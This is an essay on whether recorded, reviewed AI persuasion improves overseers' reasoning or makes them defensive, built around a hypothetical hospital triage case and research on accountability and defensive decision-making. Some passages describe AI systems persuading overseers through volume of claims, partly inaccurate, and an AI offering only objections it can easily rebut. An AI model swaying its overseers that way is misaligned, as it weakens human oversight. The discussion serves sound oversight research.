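# Accountability and recorded AI persuasion: effects on overseers' judgment

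## What is recorded, who reviews it and what accountability means

Accountability, in psychology and the study of organisations, is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. Researchers have studied how this expectation affects people's judgments and decisions since the 1970s. The same question now arises in the oversight of AI systems. An organisation can let an AI propose a course of action and leave the decision to a person, the overseer. The AI can argue for its proposal in conversation, and software can record the whole exchange. The overseer may then know, before she decides, that a reviewer will read the AI's attempts to persuade her and her replies. It is disputed whether this knowledge improves her reasoning or only makes her protect herself.

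### An example from a hospital

In an invented case, a hospital has too few intensive-care beds, and its triage rule ranks patients by their estimated chance of surviving to discharge. An AI system that helps to allocate the beds argues that the rule is morally mistaken. It says the estimates are lowest for patients whose chronic illnesses went untreated because they were poor, so the rule penalises them twice for the same disadvantage. It proposes a lottery among all patients above a minimum chance of survival. A senior doctor has the authority to accept the proposal, refuse it or refer it to the ethics committee. She types her objections, the AI answers them, and after 15 minutes she decides.

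The hospital stores the exchange, perhaps because the law requires it to. This persuasion record contains the AI's argument, the doctor's replies, her decision and any reasons she typed, but not the doubts she kept to herself or her call to a colleague halfway through. Three months later, a reviewer reads the record and evaluates her decision. He might be another clinician, a hospital lawyer or an outside inspector, and she may not know what he thinks of lotteries. He also knows how the winter turned out, which she could not have known when she decided.

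A moral proposal is harder to review than a diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a doctor was right about a tumour, but no later test can show whether drawing lots is fairer than ranking by survival. The reviewer therefore has to rely on something else, most obviously the reasoning behind the judgment.

### Why the question arises now

A human check on an AI's proposals is worth little if the AI can persuade the human regardless of their merits. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, provides good evidence on how persuasive AI systems have become. Its revised version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), describes four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

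In the first three experiments, each online participant rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and rated the stance again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Persuasive effect means the difference from that group, in percentage points.

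| Human persuaders | Their own effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had several advantages. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

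When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI. Across the conditions, persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of claims (R² = 0.89) and less closely with the number of accurate claims (R² = 0.75). Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. A reviewer with the text could check 37 claims in an afternoon, which nobody can do during a live chat.

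The fourth experiment measured donations instead of attitudes. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. The AI increased donations by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased them by just under 7 pence.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the first three experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This offers only limited reassurance about oversight, because the doctor decides within the quarter-hour, when the effect is strongest, and the new triage rule stays in force after her conviction has faded. By the time of the review, she may be defending a view she no longer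 fully holds.

It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to the doctor. The participants were survey-takers with no professional duty in the matter, their partners were strangers, the subjects were public policy and charity, and the study design did not include a reviewer. The doctor would know that she was arguing with an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. They also cite a study in which chatbots shifted people's moral stances, which is closer to the triage case. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0), but this compares persuaders and does not show that knowledge protects anyone from the AI.

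Hackenburg and colleagues list people who audit AI systems among those a system with bad objectives might sway. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (September 2026) cites the June preprint alongside work on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence.

### The components of accountability

The psychological definition of accountability goes back to *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the experiments up to that time, and centers on the person's expectation of being evaluated. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) describes accountability as a state of mind, so a person who thinks she might be evaluated is accountable even if the evaluation never takes place. In this sense, a hospital makes a doctor accountable if it tells her that it will review her records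 and then forgets to, but not if it reviews every record without telling her.

Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, list the four parts of this expectation that Lerner and Tetlock distinguished: the presence of someone who is watching, identifiability, the need to give reasons, and evaluation with consequences attached. Evaluation and consequences are better treated as separate parts, making five in total, because a hospital can easily arrange one without the other.

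| Component | What the doctor expects | What a bare record supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Being observed | Someone is watching or will look | Part of it: she knows the system keeps the text, but perhaps nobody opens it |
| Being identifiable | The decision leads back to her | All of it, if she logs in under her own name and not a shared ward account |
| Giving reasons | She will have to explain herself | Only what she happened to type; a rule must require written reasons or a later interview |
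| Being evaluated | Someone will judge her against a standard | Nothing; a rule must say who reads which records, and by what standard |
| Facing consequences | Something good or bad will follow | Nothing; a rule must say what can follow |

A bare record therefore provides much of the first two components but very little of the rest. In computer security research, Vance, Lowry and Eggett's *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* similarly treats a user's awareness that a system logs her actions and her awareness that someone audits them as separate mechanisms. Their later study, *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (2015), showed mock-up screens to employees who used a university's student-records system every day. Some screens displayed the employee's own photograph and name, some a log of activity, some signs that auditors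 had examined other users' behaviour, and some the presence of colleagues online. Each screen accompanied a story about someone looking at records in violation of university policy. The features raised the employees' sense of accountability and lowered their stated intention to act as the person in the story did.

That supports treating the components as distinct, but it is much weaker evidence about the doctor. The employees reported what they intended to do in hypothetical cases, and the behaviour was breaking a clear rule. Someone weighing a moral argument has no such rule to break, and a feature that stops people from snooping won't necessarily help them think.

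Hall and colleagues hold that accountability requires possible rewards or sanctions, but Gill and colleagues conclude that transparency alone can create it. They cite a New York charter school where teachers watch each other's lessons at least twice a week and write comments for one another. However, the school also offers no tenure and renews contracts mainly on the basis of classroom observation, so the example doesn't clearly show that transparency is enough. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because review can have informal consequences. A reviewer who thinks a doctor showed poor judgment might tell her head of department, even if no rule provides for it. A doctor whose hospital promises "no sanctions" therefore probably still has consequences in mind.

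Experiments seldom test the components of accountability separately. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) told accountable participants to sign their names and to expect a taped conversation in which they would have to explain and justify their political opinions to another participant. They promised the unaccountable participants anonymity. The researchers note that they had found the tape recorder necessary to make participants believe the conversation would happen. Because they combined taping with the other measures, any effect cannot be attributed to taping alone, and a hospital that only installs a log is using just one part of the treatment they tested.

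### Measuring how someone reasoned

Showing that review makes an overseer reason better requires a measure of reasoning. Tetlock and several of his colleagues have used integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 that trained readers give a text based on its differentiation and integration. Differentiation is the number of distinct considerations or perspectives the writer takes into account. Integration, which requires differentiation, is how far the writer connects those considerations, for instance by saying when one should outweigh another.

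Tetlock and colleagues print real answers on capital punishment to show the scale:

- **Score 1.** Execution is barbaric, the horror of the crime makes no difference, and it is hard to see why anyone disagrees. There is one consideration and no qualification.
- **Score 3.** Some crimes seem to demand death, yet courts make mistakes and might kill an innocent person. Two considerations stand side by side, and the writer leaves them there.
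- **Score 5.** People disagree because victims and criminals see the matter differently, and leniency is sometimes right. The writer ends up in favour of execution, but only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. The considerations now jointly determine the answer.

The doctor's written reasons could fall at the same levels. At level 1, she writes that medicine saves whoever it can save and that a lottery is an insult to it. At level 3, she grants that the present rule is hard on patients whom poverty made ill, but adds that a lottery would give beds to people who are likelier to die. At level 5, she connects the two points. She accepts a lottery among patients whose chances are close, because the estimates are too rough to justify ranking them and few additional patients would die. She rejects a general lottery because many more would die when patients' chances are far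 apart.

The score does not depend on which side the writer takes. It concerns the structure of thoughts and not their contents, according to the University of British Columbia's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*. Scorers can apply it to almost any verbal material, from letters to interviews, so they could apply it to a persuasion record. They can also agree fairly well, and the two scorers' ratings in the capital-punishment study correlated at 0.87. However, scores in the experiments stay near the bottom of the scale. No text in that study earned a 7, and the group averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.05. A typical effect of accountability is thus a fraction of a point, which is only part of the difference between a one-sided paragraph and one that includes a qualification. It is also doubtful that a higher score means a better judgment.

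It is also hard to tell from a persuasion record whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think, a question Lerner and Tetlock raised. Tetlock and colleagues tried to capture people's actual thinking by collecting notes that they had promised to keep confidential. The hospital has only text that the doctor wrote for a reviewer to read, and a doctor who knows that balanced paragraphs look good can write them after she has made up her mind.

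### Three positions

People who think about the doctor's situation can hold any of three views, or some mixture of them:

- Expected review makes her look for the objections to her own view before the reviewer can raise them, and so she reasons better.
- Expected review makes her choose, and write down, whatever will be easiest to defend, even where she thinks something else would be better for the patients.
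- The main value of the record lies outside her head, because it lets later reviewers catch bad arguments and gives those who build and run the AI a reason to keep its arguments honest.

The evidence on all three questions is mostly indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion without a reviewer, while Tetlock and colleagues studied how people are affected by expecting to justify themselves, with no persuader involved. The older research also does not transfer easily from one human setting to another. Hall and colleagues found 234 articles on individual accountability and responsibility, of which 57 were empirical studies in organisational settings published since 1998. *Do the Right Thing* reported different results from the laboratory research when it simulated a meeting about an advertisement with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies.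 Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and it could push them towards information that was acceptable to the people they answered to.

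## The case that expected review makes overseers reason better

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has developed the fullest argument that review can improve the doctor's reasoning. In his social contingency model, he assumes that people want approval and dislike hard thinking, and he describes a situation in which hard thinking becomes the best way to get approval. He does not assume that an observer makes people more conscientious.

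### How a wish for approval can lead to careful thought

The model includes five motives, but Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability experiments, notes that it relies mainly on two: gaining social approval and saving mental effort. (The other three are mastering a problem, getting good value out of relationships and asserting one's independence.) Applied to the hospital, the argument runs as follows:

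1. The doctor cares what the reviewer will think of her. His opinion can affect her reputation even if he has no power to punish her.
2. Working through the AI's argument takes effort. She would have to check its claims about poor patients, estimate how many lives a lottery would cost and decide how much fairness is worth.
3. If she knows that the reviewer considers lotteries irresponsible, she can win his approval without that effort by refusing the proposal. Tetlock and colleagues call this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It works partly because people seldom demand a rigorous defence of a conclusion they already share.
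4. If she doesn't know what he thinks, she can't take the shortcut. He may disagree with whatever she decides, so she prepares by working out what a critic on either side would say and whether she has an answer. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism.

She might imagine two reviewers. One favours ranking by survival and will ask how many more patients would die under a lottery. To prepare for him, she looks for that number in the AI's argument and, finding none, asks for it. The other favours lotteries and will ask why she kept a rule that penalises poor patients twice. To prepare for him, she checks whether the hospital's own figures show lower survival estimates for poorer patients. The model predicts that she will examine the argument more carefully, but not whether she will accept the proposal.

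The last step is the weakest, because there are other ways to avoid thinking. Tetlock and colleagues recognised that someone facing an unknown audience might just move to the middle of the scale, where no listener's view can be very far from their own. The doctor can do something similar by referring the proposal to the ethics committee. The researchers also expected mixtures, in which a person guesses the audience's position and moves towards it, but also criticises her own reasoning. A reviewer reading the resulting compromise could not easily tell how much of it came from thinking about patients and how much from guessing the reviewer's views.

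Tetlock expects the doctor to criticize her own reasoning pre-emptively only while she is uncommitted. Once she has taken a position she feels bound to defend, he expects her to spend most of her effort justifying it.

### Opinions and a murder trial

In one of two experiments Tetlock published in 1983, participants took positions on controversial social issues. Some expected to justify their positions to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative, and others to someone whose views they did not know. According to a summary of Tetlock's 1985 chapter *Accountability*, participants who knew the other person's views shifted their stated positions towards those views, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know the views did not shift their positions, and they thought in more complex ways. Sluga adds that the greater complexity appeared in participants' private notes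 of their thoughts, which makes it less likely that they were performing for the listener.

The model predicts this pattern, but the experiment could not show that anyone reasoned better, because nobody can mark an opinion on a controversial issue right or wrong. Tetlock's next experiments used tasks where psychologists had already found that people tend to make a particular error.

The other 1983 experiment concerned the primacy effect, the undue influence of whatever information comes first. Participants judged the evidence in a murder case. A juror who hears the prosecution's evidence first may decide that the defendant is guilty and then interpret the defence's evidence to fit, while a juror who hears the same evidence in the opposite order may come to the opposite view. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, a paper on a related bias, say that accountability improved participants'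 recall of the evidence and eliminated the primacy effect. However, Sluga reports that accountability reduced the effect only when participants learned before evaluating the evidence, rather than afterwards, that they would have to justify their judgment.

This late-notice condition helps to show whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say. Participants who learned late that they were accountable expected the same questions as those who learned early, and had the same reason to sound sensible when they gave their verdicts. If accountability changed only what people said, late notice should have worked as well as early notice. It did not, so early notice must have affected participants while they were taking in the evidence. The improvement in recall also supports this, because people can't remember more of a case merely by choosing their words carefully.

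The comparison does not show why late notice failed. Participants may have tried to reconsider but been unable to remember details they had read carelessly, or they may have formed an impression and defended it. In the hospital, the AI's whole argument stays on the screen, so a doctor who learned of the review late could reread it. That could make up for careless reading if the problem was memory, but it would help much less if she was attached to her first impression.

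Primacy is a real danger in her case because the AI opens the conversation. She first reads its claim that the present rule penalises poor patients twice, and that claim may affect how she judges everything afterwards, including her own objections.

### Essays and personality tests

In 1985, Tetlock ran an experiment on over-attribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs while giving too little weight to circumstances. In the usual test, participants read an essay defending a position and judge what its writer really thinks. They tend to assume the writer agrees with the essay, even when they know the writer had no choice of side. Accountable participants did this less because they were more sensitive to the pressures on the writer.

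This error could affect the doctor in two ways. She might believe that chronically ill patients neglected their health when they could not afford treatment, in which case accountability would make her more receptive to the AI's argument. She might also take the AI's eloquence for the considered opinion of an impartial adviser, although its developer or the hospital may have set it up to defend whatever it proposes. In that case, accountability would make her more wary.

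*Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* challenges the consensus that participants in essay experiments make an error when they infer a writer's views from an essay defending an assigned position. A writer who defends the position with conviction and good examples may well believe some of it, so a reader can reasonably take the essay as weak evidence of his views. If that is right, accountable participants became more cautious about inferring the writer's views, but not necessarily more accurate.

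Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, avoided this problem by using a task with correct answers. They showed participants how real people had answered 16 items from a personality questionnaire. Participants then predicted those people's answers to further items and rated their confidence in each prediction. Tetlock and Boettger report that accountability made the predictions more accurate and the confidence ratings more realistic.

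They also report that accountable participants thought in more complex ways, and that this difference statistically explained at least part of both improvements. This is the most direct support for the claim that review helps by changing how people reason. But the link between complex thinking and better performance is still correlational, because the researchers assigned participants to be accountable but could not assign them to think complexly. Accountable participants may have tried harder, and the extra effort could have produced both the complex notes and the better predictions.

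The improvement in accuracy is stronger evidence of better reasoning than the improvement in confidence. Suppose someone predicting another person's answers is right 60% of the time but claims to be 80% sure. If she expects to defend her predictions, she may lower her claim to 65% because modesty is safer. Her confidence is then more realistic, but she understands the person no better than before. Greater accuracy is harder to explain as caution, because it requires her to predict more of the answers correctly.

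The gain in accuracy is also less certain. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction* (2000), an experiment with 112 participants and a similar prediction task, accountability made people's confidence more realistic under some conditions but had no relation to their accuracy. More realistic confidence would still be useful, since an overseer might try a lottery on one ward before changing the rule for the whole hospital. But Tetlock's argument implies that accountability should improve more than confidence.

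### Later experiments and reviews

At about the same time, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) tested similar ideas in three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers, reported in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*. They studied primacy, ethnic stereotyping and anchoring, in which an initial number pulls a person's estimate towards it. They treated all three as cases of "freezing", where a person becomes less aware of alternatives to the judgment she has reached. They hypothesized that time pressure increases freezing and fear of evaluation reduces it. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list this work among the evidence that accountability makes people take evidence against their hypotheses more seriously. The doctor faces both pressures, with a review ahead of her and a patient waiting for a bed. If the hypothesis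 is right, the shortage of time could cancel some of the benefit of the review.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) adapted Tetlock's 1983 design, giving professional regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountable regulators took longer to decide, recalled the information more accurately, and avoided recency bias, the undue influence of the information presented last. The study also measured how well people integrated the evidence, but its summary does not list this among the improvements.

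This study is closer to the doctor's situation in the hospital than the student experiments are, because regulators, like her, often have to apply open-ended standards to cases where the right answer cannot be known even in hindsight. Recency bias is also relevant, because the AI replies to each objection she types and so has the last word as well as the first unless she stops it. However, the researchers describe their setting as still artificial. They also found that the regulators judged more accurately than the students, so results from students may not predict how much an experienced doctor could improve.

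Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability*, studied a more familiar workplace task, rating other people's performance. They had 247 undergraduates rate people in a videotaped simulation, over two sessions in two weeks, to test whether accountability affected the accuracy and favourability of the ratings. The researchers who studied regulators cite the paper as evidence that accountability can improve accuracy. However, the task is closer to the reviewer's job than to the doctor's, because the reviewer will evaluate another person's performance.

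The widest survey is *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) of 266 experiments in 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, but they warn that results from behavioural research do not always translate directly to public administration. According to the regulator study, which cites this review, longer decision time is the most frequently found effect, and the literature consists mostly of laboratory experiments (83%) and student samples (73%).

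Spending longer on a decision is good evidence of effort but only weak evidence of better reasoning, because a person can use the extra time either to look for flaws in an argument or to prepare an excuse. A tally of published experiments may also make accountability look more effective than it is. According to the review's search log, Aleksovska and colleagues looked for published articles, books and conference papers, so their tally excludes any unpublished experiments that found no effect.

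The choice of which form of accountability to test may skew the evidence further. Sluga describes later experiments on whether accountability reduces particular biases, including loss aversion, self-enhancement and the tendency to distort new information in favour of the option one already prefers. Most had encouraging results, but the researchers deliberately used the form of accountability that earlier work had recommended, with early notice and an unknown audience. Their success supports that design but is little evidence about the average hospital audit, whose designers probably had other priorities.

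Tetlock's own early tasks were also likely to show a benefit from accountability. Tetlock and Boettger concede that the experiments up to 1989 all used problems in which complex thinking was likely to reduce error. Someone who considers more of the evidence is less likely to cling to a first impression or overlook an essay writer's circumstances. Their own experiment instead mixed irrelevant details into the evidence, and accountability made the participants' judgments worse.

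Tetlock's experiments predate preregistration, the practice of publishing a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, so confidence in them depends heavily on whether other researchers get similar results. The better-supported conclusion so far is that early notice of review makes people process evidence more thoroughly. Evidence that it makes their judgments more accurate is mixed.

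### The conditions Tetlock attaches

Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He expects benefits only from carefully designed forms, in which people believe they will answer to an audience they respect, do not know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Tetlock and Mellers similarly call, in their chapter on intelligence agencies, for controlled field trials before an organisation relies on any accountability system.

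A hospital could fail to meet any of these conditions without noticing. For example, the doctor may not respect a reviewer who has never worked in intensive care. Beck quotes Lerner and Tetlock's review, which warns that people who see an audience as illegitimate may assert their own views more forcefully or stop engaging with the task. So if a hospital lawyer reads her transcripts, the doctor could become more stubborn than if nobody reviewed them.

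She may also have a fair idea of what the reviewer wants, because colleagues talk to each other and a hospital that has bought an AI system has given its staff some clue about whether it wants them to use it.

The third condition conflicts with the recording. The participants in Tetlock's experiments could think before they took a position, but the doctor types her first objections within minutes, and the software keeps them. If she writes early on that a lottery would be an insult to medicine, she knows that the reviewer will see that sentence next to her final decision. The record is meant to keep her mind open, but it could commit her to her first reaction. The hospital might reduce this problem by giving her a few minutes to consider the AI's written argument before she has to reply.

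Even if the doctor does criticise her own view, the reviewer may not appreciate it. Tetlock told Beck that researchers can distinguish self-criticism from conformity in a laboratory, but that outside it people can describe the same behaviour in opposite ways. An official who openly reconsiders may seem thoughtful to one observer and a flip-flopper to another. If the doctor changes her mind twice in a transcript, a reviewer could conclude either that she reasoned carefully or that the AI pushed her around. If she expects the second conclusion, she has a reason to keep her doubts to herself.

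Participants in the early experiments also read trial evidence, an essay or a set of questionnaire answers, none of which could respond to their doubts. The AI can, and this could help the doctor or mislead her. She can ask it for the number of additional deaths and get an answer in seconds. But if she asks what a critic would say, it may offer only objections that it can easily answer. She would then feel ready for the reviewer even though the AI had chosen the criticisms. To prevent this, she could write down her own objections before the conversation starts, or get them from someone with no stake in the proposal. Calling a colleague halfway through may have improved her reasoning more than anything in the record did.

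## The case that expected review makes overseers protect themselves

A doctor who anticipates a critic's objections can use them to correct her reasoning, as Tetlock hopes, or to pick the decision that the critic will find hardest to attack. Researchers who study blame avoidance think people often do the latter, and that they needn't be lazy or easily fooled to do it. The doctor may understand the AI's argument, conclude that a lottery would be better for the patients, and still reject the lottery because a refusal is easier to explain.

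### What makes a decision defensive

In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) call a decision defensive when a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but chooses another to protect himself against negative consequences. In one of their examples, a manager who has already made up his mind hires a consulting firm to back him up. The organisation pays for advice it doesn't need, and if the plan fails, the manager can blame the consultants.

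Inaction can also be defensive. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe officials who fail to act in the public interest because they fear a personal loss. These officials either make a different decision or do nothing.

Whether a decision is defensive depends on what the decision-maker believes. The doctor's refusal of the lottery is defensive only if she thinks the lottery is the better option. If she refuses because she thinks it would cost too many lives, her decision is not defensive, even if she is mistaken and refusing benefits her. A reviewer will struggle to identify her motive from the persuasion record, because people are unlikely to record that they are protecting themselves. Researchers have therefore asked people anonymously, or checked whether behaviour changes where the threat of blame disappears.

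### How often managers admit to it

Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers at all six levels of a large German public administration. They told the managers that decision-makers often choose the option that protects them over the one that is best for the organisation. They then asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past 12 months had "a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Eighty percent of the managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

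Artinger and colleagues consider these numbers conservative. People tend to under-report behaviour of this kind, even when researchers promise anonymity. The invitation also travelled down the hierarchy by email, with each manager forwarding it to the next level, and a manager who feared what his subordinates would say could simply not forward it. (The administration had about 20,000 managers with staff under them, of whom perhaps 1,500 to 2,700 received the invitation.)

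But the wording could have inflated the numbers. Telling people that a behaviour is frequent makes it easier to admit, and "a defensive component" is much looser than the definition. A manager who chose what he thought was best, and was also relieved that it was safe, could honestly say that the decision had a defensive component.

The managers' own examples also show that the category is broad. Of the 298 relevant ones, 35% were about avoiding conflict, mostly with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior member of his team despite being fairly confident that this would harm the service, parts of which then stalled for 16 months. Another, under pressure from above, gave a job to an internal applicant over a better-qualified external one. Both are clear cases of self-protection. However, fear of a reviewer has little to do with the further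 13% of examples that concerned a lack of resources, or the 4% that concerned a lack of motivation, such as staying with a poor IT supplier because finding a new one was too much effort.

About a third of the managers said that elected politicians directly influenced their work, which presumably exposes them to more outside scrutiny. These managers reported about as many defensive decisions as the others, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. Managers did blame politics when asked about causes, but Artinger and colleagues suspect that some were using it as a scapegoat.

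Managers whose teams looked for the cause of an error rather than a culprit reported fewer defensive decisions (r = −0.31). This is only a correlation between two sets of answers from the same people, and a manager who feels threatened may describe both his team and his own decisions more negatively.

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck et al., 2025) provides some causal evidence from a later experiment, in which 315 managers in a large organisation responded to scenarios. The experiment varied whether the leader was authentic and the level of psychological safety, meaning a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes and raise problems without punishment. Managers made more defensive decisions when both were low. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety, but had no further effect where people already felt safe. If that carries over to the hospital,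 the doctor's relationship with whoever reads her transcripts could matter more than the fact that someone reads them. However, the managers' choices were hypothetical and carried no real risk to them.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Neither study shows what happens to real decisions when the threat of blame goes away, but an exception in American malpractice law provides something close to a test. Active-duty service members treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue the doctors or the federal government for malpractice. Their family members can sue, and so can any patient the military sends to a civilian hospital.

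Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate how much care doctors provide because of possible lawsuits. They measured how much less care active-duty patients received on base than off base, and compared this with the same gap for patients who could sue in both places. They needed the second group because military hospitals might treat all patients differently from civilian hospitals for other reasons. Any additional gap for the active-duty patients should reflect the immunity.

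Patients who go off base may still be ill in different ways from those treated on base. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at base hospital closures, which send patients elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. Their appendix lists 15 closures. On average, a closure made people living nearby 23% less likely to receive their inpatient care from a military hospital. Afterwards, active-duty patients' treatment became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of the other patients.

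Overall, they estimate that immunity reduces inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The effect seems to be concentrated in diagnosis. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing.

Frakes and Gruber call this "suggestive evidence", and their estimates of the effect vary by analysis. The estimates range from about 4% to 13% when they include patients of all ages, and from about 2% to 4% when they restrict the sample to conditions that cannot wait, which are closer to intensive care. Fewer than one in 100 admitted patients died within a year, so a slight increase in deaths might be hard to detect, although they also checked readmissions and safety incidents.

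The results are good evidence that fear of consequences changes what doctors do, but they also suggest that self-reports exaggerate how much. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported some defensive practice, and an estimate by the company Jackson Healthcare that defensive decisions account for 30% of US health spending. The estimate from the military hospitals is only 5%, though it covers only inpatient care. The 93% and 5% figures could both be roughly right, because nearly every doctor can order an unnecessary scan now and then without adding much to total spending. The managers' 2.5 decisions out of 10 might similarly include many that cost their organisation very little.

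The immunity removed the threat of lawsuits but presumably left these doctors' superiors, colleagues and medical records in place, so the evidence is mostly about the effect of consequences rather than of being observed. A hospital might therefore reduce defensiveness by limiting what can follow from a review, while still keeping the record. But the doctor with the triage proposal faces an internal review, which is a much milder threat than a lawsuit, so the effect could be smaller to begin with.

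The other difference is how much self-protection can harm other people. When a doctor orders an extra scan, the patient usually loses some time and someone else pays some money. If she refuses a fairer triage rule, a patient could die. Decent people may protect themselves less when doing so could harm others that badly. NBER also notes that military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary and that active-duty patients are unusually healthy, either of which could make the effect different elsewhere.

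### Staying with a policy that is failing

The doctor was making a first choice, but fear of judgment can also keep people committed to a choice they have already made. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, reviews research on people who respond to a setback by putting more resources into the same plan, often because doing so might recover the loss.

*The trapped administrator* (Fox and Staw, 1979) reports an experiment in which participants played an administrator whose policy had turned out badly. Fox and Staw varied how secure the administrator's job was and how strongly the board had resisted the policy. Participants committed most to the failing policy when their job was insecure and the board had been sceptical from the start.

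The sceptical board discouraged participants from checking their reasoning, though such an audience might be expected to encourage it, probably because admitting the failure would have proved the sceptics right. This doesn't contradict Tetlock, who expects benefits only before people commit themselves, because these participants were already committed. The result resembles the defensive bolstering that Tetlock and colleagues measured in 1989, and it shows how narrow his conditions are. Suppose the doctor accepts the lottery over her department's objections, on a contract that ends in the spring, and more patients die in the first month than she expected. Having to defend the lottery in a review could lead her to continue it longer than she should.

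It was only a role-play, with no real jobs at stake, but administrators may be right that changing course looks bad. In *The Paradox of Precedent*, Evans and Medcof looked for ways to reduce the negative ratings an administrator receives for experimenting. They hypothesised that it would help him to link his behaviour to that of a colleague who was also experimenting. If that hypothesis is correct, the doctor has a reason to look for another hospital that uses a lottery, whether or not its patients resemble hers.

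People also protect themselves after the event with excuses. Markman and Tetlock (2000), in *I couldn't have known*, made some participants accountable for a stock investment that then had a result nobody could have foreseen. These participants were particularly likely to say, correctly, that they couldn't have known, and so to deny responsibility. An overseer who expects to need this excuse may avoid finding things out. If the doctor never asks how many additional patients would die under a lottery, she can say later that nobody told her, whereas if she asks, the record will show that she knew. A reviewer can discourage this by looking for obvious questions that she failed to ask.

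### Passing the decision on

The doctor can also avoid deciding. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied this with arguments about free trade. Participants read either strong arguments on both sides or strong arguments on one side and weak ones on the other. Some then expected their own views to stay anonymous, some expected to justify them to supporters of free trade, and some expected to justify them to both supporters and opponents.

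The most complex thinking came from participants who had read strong arguments on both sides and expected to face both audiences. This supports Tetlock's account. But participants also tried to avoid being accountable by passing the decision to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation. They were willing to spend relatively more time and energy to avoid the conflicting audiences.

That last finding is hard to reconcile with the social contingency model, in which people take shortcuts largely to save effort. Participants who work harder to avoid an audience aren't saving effort. They seem to dislike the confrontation itself, and if so, making it harder for the doctor to avoid the confrontation would not necessarily make her think. The finding also means that the same review could improve the reasoning of overseers who make the decision while increasing the number who avoid making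 it. A hospital that scored only the transcripts with a final decision would detect the improvement but not the increase in avoidance.

The doctor can easily avoid deciding by referring the proposal to the ethics committee, asking the AI for one more analysis, or leaving it for whoever is on duty tomorrow. Referral may well be right, since a committee has more time and can hear from more people. It becomes defensive when she thinks she already knows the best answer and wants somebody else to be responsible for it. If many overseers do this, decisions pile up with people further from the patients. Hajnal (2005), in *Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies*, describes similar behavior in Hungarian ministries, where managers avoided decisions by pushing them up the hierarchy, and proposes that this was an important source of the government's performance problems. This preliminary investigation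 does not isolate the effect of accountability.

### How blame moves the threshold for accepting

A defensive overseer does not necessarily refuse. Artinger and colleagues warn against equating defensiveness with avoiding risk. They describe a manager who thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying, and if it fails, many others will have made the same mistake.

A simple calculation shows how blame can push the doctor either way. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Let:

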